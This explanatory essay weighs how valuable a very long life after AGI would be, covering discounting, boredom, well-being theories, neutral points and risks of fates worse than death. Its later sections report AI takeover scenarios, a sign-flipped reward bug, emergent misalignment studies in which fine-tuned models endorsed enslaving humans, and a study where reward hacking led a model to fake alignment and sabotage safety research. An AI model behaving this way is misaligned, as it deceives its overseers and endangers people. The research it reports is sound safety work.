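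If a year of Haydn's life is worth 1 and a year of the oyster's is worth 0.001, the linear view favours the oyster once its life lasts more than 77,000 years. *Theories of Well-being* uses a similar choice against Jeremy Bentham's view that pleasure is what makes a life good. If Bentham were right, a person would choose a long enough oyster's life over a fulfilling human one. Discounting at 3% avoids this result, since even an endless oyster's life is worth only 0.033. But discounting gives the wrong explanation, because the oyster's life doesn't seem worse merely because most of its pleasure comes late.

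In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit described lives that contain nothing bad but hardly anything good, only "muzak and potatoes". He used them mainly to ask whether a huge population living this way could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. But he also thought that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternity of muzak and potatoes. On this view, no amount of mild contentment can make up for losing the best things in life.

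Defenders of the linear view can challenge this with a series of small trades. Start with 100 superb years, then reduce their quality by a tenth and make the life ten times as long. Most people would accept that trade, and the next one on the same terms. After 66 trades, the quality is less than a thousandth of what it was, and the life is extraordinarily long and close to the oyster's. Anyone who prefers the original century has to reject at least one of these trades, and it is hard to say which. *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a Substack essay, accepts the result and argues that the oyster's life is better by orders of magnitude.

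People may also be bad at imagining such long times. Parfit held that a case nobody can imagine cannot test a moral principle. He applied this to a creature whose life is millions of times more worth living than a human's, but not to the muzak-and-potatoes population, because people can imagine one drab life and then suppose that there are very many. Arguably, they can also imagine one drab year and then suppose very many. Still, an intuition that is almost the same for a million years as for a billion is weak evidence of how much the extra years are worth.

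The oyster argument therefore limits the value of long lives that are barely good, but not the value of a thousand years of Haydn's quality. A similar argument applies to bad lives. A million years at −0.01 add up to −10,000, as does a century at −100, but many people would think the century of torture far worse than any amount of mild discomfort. If they are right, a long life slightly below zero is less of a danger than its total suggests, but the argument does not reduce the danger of a life that is both long and terrible.

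### Would a long life become boring?

A life might also start well and get worse as it goes on. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir that stopped her ageing at 42. She is now 342. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she has become bored and cold. She refuses another dose and dies.

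Williams argued that people have reason to go on living because they have categorical desires, which do not depend on already expecting to be alive, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. A wish for comfortable shoes is different, because it matters only if the person will be there to wear them. Williams thought that someone whose character stays the same forever will eventually exhaust their categorical desires. If their character keeps changing so that they find new ones, it is unclear why they should now care about the life of the person they will become.

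In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that only some pleasures run out. Climbing a mountain to overcome a fear of heights may be worth doing only once. But people return to good food, music, sex and prayer throughout their lives, and Fischer saw no reason why they should tire of these pleasures if they spread them out among other activities. He also pointed out that people's characters already change over an ordinary lifetime, yet they still care about their own futures.

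Makropulos is a poor guide to life after AGI in one respect, because she is the only person who doesn't age and so outlives everyone she knows. If many people received the treatment, they could keep their friends. But Fischer's reply doesn't prove that pleasures can repeat for thousands of years, since nobody has lived that long.

The tedium argument limits the value of long good lives, though perhaps not by much. Suppose someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years enjoys life until 300 years from now, after which each year is worth nothing to them. They can expect about 270 good years, almost seven times the 40 they have today. Boredom can make the total negative only if they aren't free to end their life when it becomes tedious. In this example, a quality of −0.24 instead of zero in the tedious years would cancel out the good ones. The argument gives no reason to think that severe pain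 becomes less bad with repetition.

### Caring about a distant self

Parfit thought that people could have good reason to care less about their distant futures, though not merely because those futures are distant. In *Reasons and Persons*, he argues that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memories, intentions and character traits that last from one time to another. According to the profile *How To Be Good*, he believed that most people care about their future because it is theirs, and that this instinct rests on a mistake. Psychological connections come in degrees and usually weaken over long periods, so a person who will have very little in common with their self in a thousand years might reasonably care less about what happens to that self.

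The philosopher Jeff McMahan developed a similar idea in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He imagined a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill them within five years. A treatment would let them live a long and happy life, but it would erase all their memories and radically change their personality. On the linear view they should obviously accept it, but McMahan thought many people would strongly oppose taking it. He concluded that the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on both the benefit's size and how closely they are tied to the self who will receive it.

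These views work like a discount rate that depends on how fast someone changes. If a person's ties to their future self weaken by half every century, the rate is about 0.7% a year. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 131 weighted years, compared with 31 for a life expectancy of 40, so the longer life is worth about four times as much. Someone who kept their memories and changed slowly would have a lower rate, and treatments that preserved memory could lower it further. This is a better reason for discounting than pure time preference, because the distant years would actually lack some of the ties to the present self.

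If weakening psychological ties make distant flourishing matter less to a person now, they should make distant suffering matter less too, since the future self is just as loosely connected to the present person in both cases. But people's fear of pain may not weaken with those ties. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Williams imagined being told that he would be tortured tomorrow, and then that he would first lose all his memories and have his character replaced. He thought he would still fear the torture, and that the loss of his memories and character would only give him more to fear. If that fear is reasonable, weaker ties reduce what a person can hope for from the distant future more than they reduce what the person has to fear from it.

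## How good would an ordinary year be?

Multiplying years by quality requires an account of what makes a year good for the person living it. Philosophers mostly defend one of three accounts, and the same year after AGI can be much better on one than on another.

On the experience theory, or hedonism, how good a year is depends only on how it feels. On the preference theory, it depends on how far people get what they want. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, the economist Tyler Cowen illustrated the difference with animals, which he said may live in terror but almost certainly want to stay alive. Their lives could therefore be below zero on the experience theory and above zero on the preference theory.

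People want more than pleasant experiences. Slashdot's *What Do People Want?* quotes the abstract of an economics paper in which respondents put the most weight on their family's well-being, financial security and health. Happiness surveys can miss such things. According to *Would you choose to be happy*, these surveys are a strong guide to whether people are getting what they want only if people care solely about their own experiences.

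Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* includes knowledge, health, personal achievements and autonomy among its examples. It also describes versions that treat each of these goods as the absence of something bad. If welfare is only the absence of bad things, no year can be better than neutral, and neither can even a wonderful post-AGI life.

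The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank (*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, 1974). AGI might make something similar possible. Suppose a woman spends a year in a simulation, believing she is curing diseases and raising children, and enjoys every day. On the experience theory, this is a superb year. On the preference theory, it is superb if she wanted the experience, but poor if she wanted to cure real people. On an objective list, she may have her health, but she has achieved very little and most of what she believes about her life is false.

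Most people say they would refuse to enter the machine, as Nozick expected. But when Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already in one, only about half wanted to leave. Some of the reluctance to enter may therefore come from attachment to a familiar life.

### Where are people now?

Pollsters often ask people to imagine a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they are on. The world average is about 5.1. We can't tell from this how good an average life is unless we also know which step marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

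The choice of zero point can change the value of a life severalfold. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) gives the example of someone who would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10. If the zero point is 5, each year is worth two points and the total is 60, but if it is 2, the total is 150. Dupret and Plant collected eight estimates of the zero point, which ranged from 0.56 to 6.05 and averaged 2.58 when weighted by sample size.

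Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question. In a British pilot survey, Happier Lives Institute's *Comparability linearity and neutrality pilot report*, people said on average that they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with life at a score of 5.3, but indifferent between being alive and dead at 1.3. Some may have put the second score so low because they imagined a bad spell that would pass, or felt uncomfortable saying that any life was not worth living.

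We can estimate how many people each answer would put below zero using a simulation in Grilo (2022), *Global life satisfaction distribution*. It covers 142 countries with 95% of the world's population. The shares below are rough readings of its results.

| Zero point on the ladder | Basis | People below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Grilo's assumption, from two small studies | 6% |
| 1.26 | Life is no longer worth living (79 people) | 9% |
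| 2.58 | Weighted average of the eight estimates | 20% |
| 5.30 | Neither satisfied nor dissatisfied (128 people) | 51% |
| 6.05 | Minimally acceptable for an extra year (101 people) | 60% |

Grilo had to assume a bell-shaped spread of answers in each country, and people in different countries may use the ladder differently. Still, the last two rows are hard to believe as estimates of whose life is worth living, because they imply that more than half of humanity would be better off without their remaining years. Dupret and Plant think 5 may be too high for this reason, and that 0 may be too low because even a life of constant agony could then never count as bad.

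They also suggest that the right zero point depends on the theory of welfare. If only happiness matters, the natural zero on a happiness scale is the middle, where someone is neither happy nor unhappy. If only a person's own judgement of their life matters, each person may be entitled to set their own zero. The two zero points can describe the same life, because someone who rates their life at 2 out of 10 might still expect to be happy about as often as unhappy.

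Another way to find the zero point is to ask about individual moments. Three psychologists contacted 8,500 people at random times and asked what they were doing and whether they would skip to the end of it if they could. The task would still get done, and they would miss only the experience. Abdaal's *The Skip Test* takes this account from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). On average, people chose to skip about 40% of their waking hours. The blog post *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022) calculates that this is 23 years of an American adult's life and treats all of them as worse than nothing.

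That reading is too gloomy, because people may want to skip even a mildly pleasant train journey if they are impatient to arrive. Counting hours also ignores how good or bad they are. If the skipped 40% of hours have a weight of −0.2 and the rest a weight of 1, the average is still 0.52. MacAskill reports that when the researchers compared the strength of good and bad experiences, about 12% of participants had a negative total. The study was unpublished when his book appeared, so readers could not check the method.

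MacAskill also describes a survey in which 40% of Americans said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 16% said the reverse, and 44% said the two were about equal. Nine per cent wished they had never been born. He tentatively concludes that about 10% of people worldwide have lives below zero. This seems a reasonable guess, though setting the zero point at 2.58 would double it. A much longer life would benefit those people only if their lives also improved.

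### How much better could a year get?

Bostrom expects life after a successful AGI launch to be of "immensely higher quality" than life now, and in one of his models it is twice as good. If zero is at 2.58 on the ladder, a life twice as good as today's average is at about 7.7. That is close to the average in Finland, and about a fifth of people worldwide are already there or higher. The top of the ladder would be 2.9 times as good as today's average. But if zero were at 5, today's average would be barely positive and the top would be about 36 times as good. A claim that life will be many times better therefore means little without a zero point.

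Curing disease would not double the average quality of a year. The World Health Organization put global life expectancy in 2019 at about 73 years, and healthy life expectancy, which subtracts time lost to illness and disability, at about 63.5. On these figures, people lose about 13% of their lives to ill health, so ending it would raise the average quality of a year by about 15%. Healthy people would notice little change, but for someone with severe depression or constant pain, the quality of a year might rise from below zero to well above it.

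Getting rid of unwanted tasks might do more. In the skipping example, if machines did the chores and those hours became as good as the rest, the average would rise from 0.52 to 1. This assumes that people would fill the time with things they enjoy, but many already spend hours of free time on things they later regret.

Larger improvements would probably require changes to the brain. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI could help cure most mental illness and then relieve everyday problems such as anxiety and poor concentration. People already have moments of love, creative inspiration and deep peace, and he thinks these could fill much more of their lives.

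The case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, suggests that people can live normal lives with far less distress than most of us have. Habib and colleagues (2019) found that she had a rare genetic mutation, felt almost no pain, and had the lowest possible scores on questionnaires about anxiety and depression. But she had often burned or cut herself without noticing, so copying her biology would be risky.

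Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem and people can reshape their own minds. Pleasure is his first answer to the worry that such a life would be empty. He adds that people could have richer experiences, do things for their own sake, and take on purposes they invent or get from their communities and traditions. Such a life could be good under all three theories, whereas a life of pure artificial bliss might be good only under the experience theory.

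People have got used to past improvements, which gives some reason to expect less. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) found that 22 lottery winners rated their happiness at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for a similar group who had not won. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. This suggests that people adapt to wealth only partly, and perhaps more in how they feel than in how they judge their lives. A treatment that raised someone's normal mood might not wear off in the same way, because it would change the process of adaptation.

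AGI could make everyone richer, but status is harder to increase for everyone, because not everyone can be above average. Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the smaller income.

People might also lose their sense of purpose. Unemployed people are much less satisfied with life than people with jobs, even after researchers allow for lost income. But Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they reached retirement, although their daily lives had hardly changed. Much of the harm seems to come from failing to do what society expects of someone of working age. If nobody had to work, that part of the harm might disappear.

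A deeper loss of purpose could remain. Bostrom points out that if a pill could keep people fit, they would no longer need to go to the gym. Technology could, he argues, make many other hobbies unnecessary in the same way. On the experience theory, this matters only if people feel worse, but on an objective list that includes achievement, it is a loss even if they feel wonderful.

A weight between 1 and 3 therefore seems reasonable for a year in a good post-AGI world where human minds stay much as they are. Higher weights are possible, but they depend on changing how people feel and on a theory that counts the full improvement in feeling as a benefit.

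### Surviving without control

People could also survive AGI but lose control over their future. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, they have less reason to do so. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for rules that favour AI, and AI-made media can change what people believe and value. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, until people can no longer steer the economy or the state.

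How good life would be depends on what people still had. If they kept their homes, health care and friends, most years would probably be above zero on both the experience theory and the preference theory. Family, security and health matter so much to people that most of their strong preferences would be met, though anyone who badly wanted a say in the future would score lower on the preference theory. Of the goods on an objective list, people would lose autonomy and many chances to achieve things, but they could keep friendship and knowledge.

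These comforts might not last. AI-run companies might outbid people for land and energy, much as rising rents now push poor residents out of cities. Poverty alone might not make life worse than dying, since the people surveyed in Ghana and Kenya put that threshold at only 0.56. But years of hunger and untreated illness could have negative value on all three theories.

A sudden takeover by AI would be more dangerous. The LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth, because it could use the planet's matter and energy for its own goals and because people might try to stop it or build a rival. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks a large fraction of people would die but considers extinction unlikely. He calls the topic very speculative.

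An AI might have to give up very little to spare people. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. If it spent a billionth of the Sun's output on eight billion people, each would have almost 20,000 times as much energy as the average person uses now. So even an AI that cared only slightly about people could give them very comfortable lives. It might have to give up more early on, when protecting the Earth could slow its growth or leave it open to attack.

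Greenblatt thinks most people should act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%. The percentage does make a large difference to V, however. If someone has a 30% chance of facing a takeover, their chance of both facing and surviving one is 22.5% in the first case and 3% in the second. If survivors live 1,000 years at a weight of 0.5, the first chance adds about 113 quality-adjusted years and the second adds 15. At a weight of −0.5, they subtract the same amounts.

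The value of an ordinary year depends on why the AI spares people. If it cares a little about what they want, their years could be well above zero on the preference and experience theories, and could include most of the goods on an objective list except control. If it keeps them only as specimens to study, it has no reason to make them happy. They might have food and shelter but little company or freedom, and their years could fall below zero on any of the theories.

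A few people who owned the most powerful AI systems could hold similar power over everyone else. Rulers of oil-rich states also depend less on taxes and workers, and they have treated their citizens very differently. Kuwait provides its citizens with free health care and often a government job. In Equatorial Guinea, many people have stayed poor while the ruling family has grown very rich. Owners of AGI could be far more generous than the rulers of either country while giving up only a tiny share of their wealth.

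If the rulers were generous, an ordinary year would probably be well above zero on the experience theory, though envy and insecurity would lower it. On the preference theory, it would be positive for people who mainly want a safe and comfortable life with their families. It would rate lower on objective lists that include freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. The year could still be above zero if it contained enough other goods. Rulers who chose to be cruel would be a far worse danger.

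### A slightly bad year, repeated for centuries

A very long life can have a large negative total even if nobody is cruel. A system could keep people safe, fed and healthy but leave them lonely and bored. If it measured success by how long they live and how rarely they complain, nothing would prompt it to change. A badly run care home can be like this today, even if the staff mean well.

If each year has a weight of −0.1, a life expectancy of 1,400 years comes to −140 quality-adjusted years. A 30% chance of this life lowers V by 42, slightly more than the average person's remaining 40 years are worth at today's quality. Forty such years would come to only −4. The loss becomes large because medicine keeps people alive for so long while nothing improves their lives.

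People who were free to end their lives might still go on living because they feared death, hoped for something better or did not want to abandon their friends. On the preference theory, a strong wish to go on living could give these years positive value, so the danger is greatest on the experience theory. The danger is also smaller if no number of slight harms can add up to a great one, as the comparison of torture with mild discomfort suggested.

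People living this way might not know whether they were gaining or losing by it. If they rated every year 4 out of 10 for 1,400 years, a zero point of 2.58 would give a total gain of almost 2,000 ladder points, while a zero point of 5.3 would give a loss of about 1,800.

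## What could make surviving worse than dying, and how likely is it?

Severe suffering can make a life worse than death far sooner than slightly bad years, which would have to continue for centuries to do much damage. If a year at today's quality is worth 1, four years at −10 each cancel out forty ordinary ones.

Many people already think that some lives are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom said that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. The patients had not necessarily experienced these conditions. Stronger evidence comes from countries that allow voluntary euthanasia, where some people in bad conditions have chosen to die.

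Bostrom's model contains no outcome worse than dying. He sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including digital minds and trade between superintelligences, and one reader assumed he was setting aside s-risks too. Another reader objected that fates worse than death happen every day, and added that medicine powerful enough to cure every disease would also let people inflict much worse suffering than they can now.

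### What counts as an s-risk?

The older term "existential risk" covers anything that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its potential, so it groups an empty future with a miserable one. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wanted to separate the two in their 2016 paper on astronomical suffering for the Center on Long-Term Risk, because many people would consider the miserable future worse than extinction.

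Sotala and Gloor measure an s-risk against all past suffering on Earth and describe three kinds of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that the total suffering is enormous. In a net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time, so someone placed there at random is more likely to be unhappy than happy. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

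*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of something else, just as factory farms make animals suffer because people want cheap meat. Agential s-risks arise when someone intends the harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat. Natural s-risks involve suffering that no powerful agent causes, such as that of wild animals if they lived on many planets. Baumann warns that his examples may be only a small part of the total, and that others may be as hard to foresee now as the atomic bomb was in the Middle Ages.

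Natural s-risks hardly affect people now alive. Incidental s-risks would mostly affect animals and artificial minds. Agential s-risks are the most likely to involve people now alive, because hatred and revenge are usually directed at particular people or groups.

A person can also have a life worse than death without any s-risk. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) treats "personal disasters" and astronomical suffering as separate risks. Even the torture of everyone now alive might not count as an s-risk, because it might not vastly exceed all past suffering, although nothing could be worse for the people involved. If it went on for a thousand years, eight billion people would suffer for a total of eight trillion years. The roughly 117 billion people born so far have lived for a total of about three trillion years, assuming an average life of 25 years, and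 animals have lived for far longer.

### Permanent rule by cruel people

Today's tyrants depend on other people, and they eventually die. Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors declared an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners from the labour camps. A ruler who controlled AGI would not need human soldiers and police, who might refuse orders. If the ruler had also stopped ageing, there might never be a need for a successor.

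In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could keep a regime's goals fixed for millions of years or longer. It could store an exact record of those goals, check every later system against that record and put down any resistance. Such a regime could outlast the people it ruled, even if they lived for 1,400 years.

Permanent rule would make life worse than death only if the rulers also had some reason to be cruel. Some people want to hurt others, and groups can give them the freedom to do it. Sotala and Gloor mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that punished dissent, and even "impure thoughts", with rituals amounting to torture.

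Revenge may be a more dangerous motive than sadism because it is so common. Few people enjoy hurting strangers, but many think that serious criminals deserve to suffer. Sotala and Gloor point out that a society with advanced technology could keep criminals alive indefinitely in order to torture them. Even an ordinary prison would be far worse in a world without ageing, because a life sentence could last 1,400 years. A ruler who was not a sadist could still impose such sentences on political opponents in the belief that they deserved them.

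### Would the powerful be cruel or merely indifferent?

Readers argued about this in the comments on Bostrom's paper. One of them, cousin_it, thought Bostrom had neglected the possibility that AGI leaves many people in servitude they cannot escape. AI companies might succeed in making AI obey its owners, who could then dominate everyone else forever. Cousin_it saw little reason in history to expect the powerful to be kind by choice.

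Another commenter replied that servitude has usually had an economic purpose, which disappears once machines do everything better than people. In this commenter's view, the outcome then depends on whether the powerful want to hurt the poor or are mostly selfish, and so happy to help when it costs them almost nothing. The commenter imagined a tech executive ruling as God-Emperor over a luxurious utopia whose inhabitants he has brainwashed into gratitude.

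The other side replied that powerful people want to feel socially dominant, and that this desire doesn't depend on economics. Kings made their subjects call them "Your Majesty" although the title earned the kings nothing. But a ruler can enjoy deference from people who are comfortable rather than in agony, and some rulers might prefer admirers to victims.

Another commenter argued that if rulers had complete power over everyone else, at least some of them would be sadists, so some places would become as awful as possible. The commenter compared powerless people to farm animals, whose suffering most people tolerate. Someone else pointed out that many Minecraft players have unlimited power over the game's villagers and don't torture them. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the villagers feel nothing, and farmers keep animals for meat, whereas the owners of AGI would need nothing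 from people.

Even if some places would be terrible, a given person might not end up in one. Suppose 5% of potential rulers are sadists. If a single ruler controls the world, there is a 5% chance that everyone lives under a sadist. If 100 rulers each control 1% of the population, it is more than 99% likely that at least one is a sadist, but each person still has only a 5% chance of living under one. Dividing power therefore doesn't raise the average person's risk, and could lower it if people can move or other rulers intervene.

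The 5% is invented, and the true figure depends on how people come to control AGI. Ruthless people may be more likely to seize power than to inherit it or win it in an election. Indifference seems more likely than cruelty overall, because rulers don't have to be unusual to be indifferent. But an indifferent ruler may do nothing to stop a cruel subordinate.

### AI that almost shares human values

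An AI that shares most human values has more reason to keep people alive than one with no interest in them, so a small error in an AI's goals could be worse for survivors than a large one. Brian Tomasik, a researcher on suffering, made this argument in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* (2018).

An AI might learn, for example, that human life is sacred but not that pain matters. It would protect people from every cause of death but do nothing for someone in constant agony. Or it might learn human ideas of justice too literally, and give wrongdoers the endless punishment that some religious traditions describe.

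An error in the AI's values would make life worse than death only if the AI still cared enough about people to keep them alive, but not about how they feel. Most errors would not be like this. For example, an AI that undervalued art or privacy would make life poorer but not hellish.

Today's language models also learn about human values from a vast amount of human writing, in which pain is almost always bad. It would be odd for a system trained this way to understand everything about human life except suffering. It could more plausibly copy mistakes that people make, because their writing contains those too. Many people believe, for example, that nobody should be allowed to die by choice, or that some criminals deserve to suffer without limit.

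### A reversed objective

A small programming mistake may be enough to give an AI the opposite of a good goal. Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI describe an example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what people rated lowest.

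The same bug that reversed the reward also reversed a penalty for straying from ordinary language, so the model kept writing fluent text instead of the gibberish that a reversed reward alone would normally have produced. The researchers had told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit writing, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished.

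The model did no lasting harm, but the case shows that a reversed objective can produce competent behaviour rather than random failure. The model wrote explicit text because the raters had clear instructions about what to mark down. In the same way, an AI with a detailed measure of human welfare would also have a detailed description of the worst possible life, and if the measure's sign were reversed, the AI would aim for that life.

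In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that an AGI's design should be kept far from any that would produce fates worse than death. One way is to give the system limited tasks instead of a complete account of human values. If someone reversed the goal of an AI that only designs medicines, it might make poisons, but it would have no reason to keep anyone alive in misery.

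People monitoring a system would easily notice a mistake as crude as the one in 2019. Developers also test models before release, and a model that always gave the worst answer would fail immediately. They now combine many sources of feedback, so flipping a single plus or minus sign may not reverse everything a model has learned about good and bad. The danger is greater if the reversal happens after testing, or in a system already powerful enough to resist correction.

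### Models that turn hostile after narrow training

More recent experiments show that a model's behaviour can turn bad without a reversed sign. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

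The researchers also trained a model on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model showed almost no sign of the problem, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

Other teams soon found similar effects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI linked the behaviour to patterns inside the model that correspond to a toxic character. They also found that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

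Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more natural cause in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behaviour and sabotage AI safety research, although nobody had trained it to do either.

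These results weaken one reason for thinking that a failed AI would be indifferent to people. A language model has learned from human writing what a villain is like, and a narrow error in training can make it act more like one. If a much more powerful system failed in the same way, it might be hostile rather than indifferent.

But the experiments do not show that any model has a stable wish to make people suffer. Most of the evidence is written answers, and the models often answered normally. Many of the bad answers were about power or killing, and acting on them would lead to death rather than a long life of misery. To torment people for centuries, an AI would have to pursue cruelty consistently while staying competent enough to keep control, and none of these experiments produced anything like that.

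### Threats between powerful systems

An AI might also harm people because another AI cares about them. Suppose one AI wants resources that belong to a second, which values human welfare. Even if the first has no interest in making people suffer, it could threaten to torture them unless the second hands over the resources.

A threat that works never has to be carried out. The danger comes when the threatening side has committed itself to following through and the other side refuses, perhaps because it thinks the threat is a bluff or has a policy of never giving in. If a successful threat gains 100 units and carrying out a failed one loses 20, a system gains on average as long as more than one in six threats succeeds, so it could benefit from making threats even if it had to carry out most of them.

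Two very capable systems would have strong reasons to avoid this harm. They might be able to inspect each other's plans and reach a deal that leaves both better off. Others would also have little reason to threaten a system that could prove it never gives in to threats. But if the system adopted that policy too late, or the other side did not believe it, the harm could still happen.

Baumann has also proposed giving an AI a "surrogate goal", an added concern for something that matters to nobody else. For example, the AI might care about stopping anyone from making platinum spheres of a particular size. An opponent could then threaten to make the spheres instead of threatening to hurt people, and nobody would suffer if the opponent carried out the threat. The idea works only if opponents believe that the AI cares about the spheres as much as about people.

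Living people could be useful hostages against an AI built to protect them. Artificial minds may be more useful, because an attacker could create billions of them without capturing anyone. If the AI cares equally about all minds, an attacker has little need to take living people hostage.

### People kept alive against their will

All these routes become much worse if the victims cannot die. Death has always limited how long anyone can suffer, but advanced medicine could remove that limit. Sotala and Gloor imagine slaves whose owners heal every injury so that they can inflict it again.

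This could happen without anyone being cruel. Doctors and governments already keep some people alive against their wishes. The United States military force-fed hunger strikers at Guantánamo Bay, and many countries forbid doctors to help a patient die. These policies often have humane reasons, since many suicidal people later recover and are glad to be alive. An AI that applied such policies without exceptions could prevent every death, including the deaths of people who would never recover.

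Being kept alive can make a temporary misfortune permanent, and it removes the limit that death would place on the loss from a mediocre life. But it does not make a good life bad, so this route is best counted together with whatever does make the life bad.

### From an s-risk to one person's risk

Someone deciding whether they want to survive AGI can estimate their personal risk from s-risks by multiplying the chance that an s-risk occurs, the chance that people now alive would be among its victims, and the chance that they themselves would be one of those people.

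Many s-risks would not harm living people. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that builds huge numbers of worker programs and controls them with pain, because pain guides behaviour efficiently. It might also run detailed simulations of human beings to study psychology and then delete them. Living people would make poor substitutes because they work slowly and an experimenter cannot restart them from the same point. If the superintelligence cared only about humans, its programs could suffer on an astronomical scale while everyone now alive lived in comfort.

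People who upload their minds would be at greater risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers a world where most minds are uploads that work constantly, and notes that anxious minds might be more productive than happy ones. If so, competition would favour employers who kept their workers miserable. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), expects uploads to work most of the time but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his optimism depends on productivity and happiness being correlated.

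The last step depends on how many people the harm reaches. A United Nations inquiry in 2014 estimated that North Korea held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners, or about 0.3% to 0.5% of its population. Roughly 18 million people passed through the Soviet labour camps between 1930 and 1953, perhaps a tenth of the population. Those governments needed most of their people to work and fight. Rulers with AGI would not need them, but would also have less need to frighten people into obedience. An AI with a reversed objective might harm everyone.

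The three chances differ so much between routes that each route needs its own calculation. All the numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Route | An s-risk of this kind occurs | Living people are among the victims | A given living person is a victim | Personal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering of artificial workers and simulated minds | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.005% |
| Permanent cruel rule | 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 0.023% |
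| Threats between AI systems | 0.5% | 10% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Near miss or reversed objective | 0.1% | 80% | 90% | 0.072% |

If no two of these routes happen together, the chance of an s-risk is 6.1%, but the personal risk is more than fifty times lower, at about 0.11%, or one in 900. Two-thirds of the personal risk comes from the least likely route, because that route would affect nearly everyone.

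The estimate also has to include lives worse than death that aren't part of an s-risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a lasting regime that treats 1% of its people as badly as North Korea treats its political prisoners. For someone who would live under that regime, this adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a life worse than death, raising it by almost half. The danger would be greater for a well-known critic of the future rulers than for someone they had never heard of.

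### What estimates exist?

There are few published numbers for these steps. Baumann leaves the likelihood of his scenarios open and calls them informed guesses. In their 2016 paper, Althaus and Gloor think expected future happiness is greater than expected future suffering, plausibly by quite a bit, but they reject a ratio of a million to one, which some prominent effective altruists had suggested to them. Such a ratio compares total happiness and suffering among all future minds, so we can infer little from it about the chance that a person alive today will have a terrible life.

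Surveys of AI researchers cover a broader question. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers divided 100% probability among five possible long-term effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote its *FAQ*.

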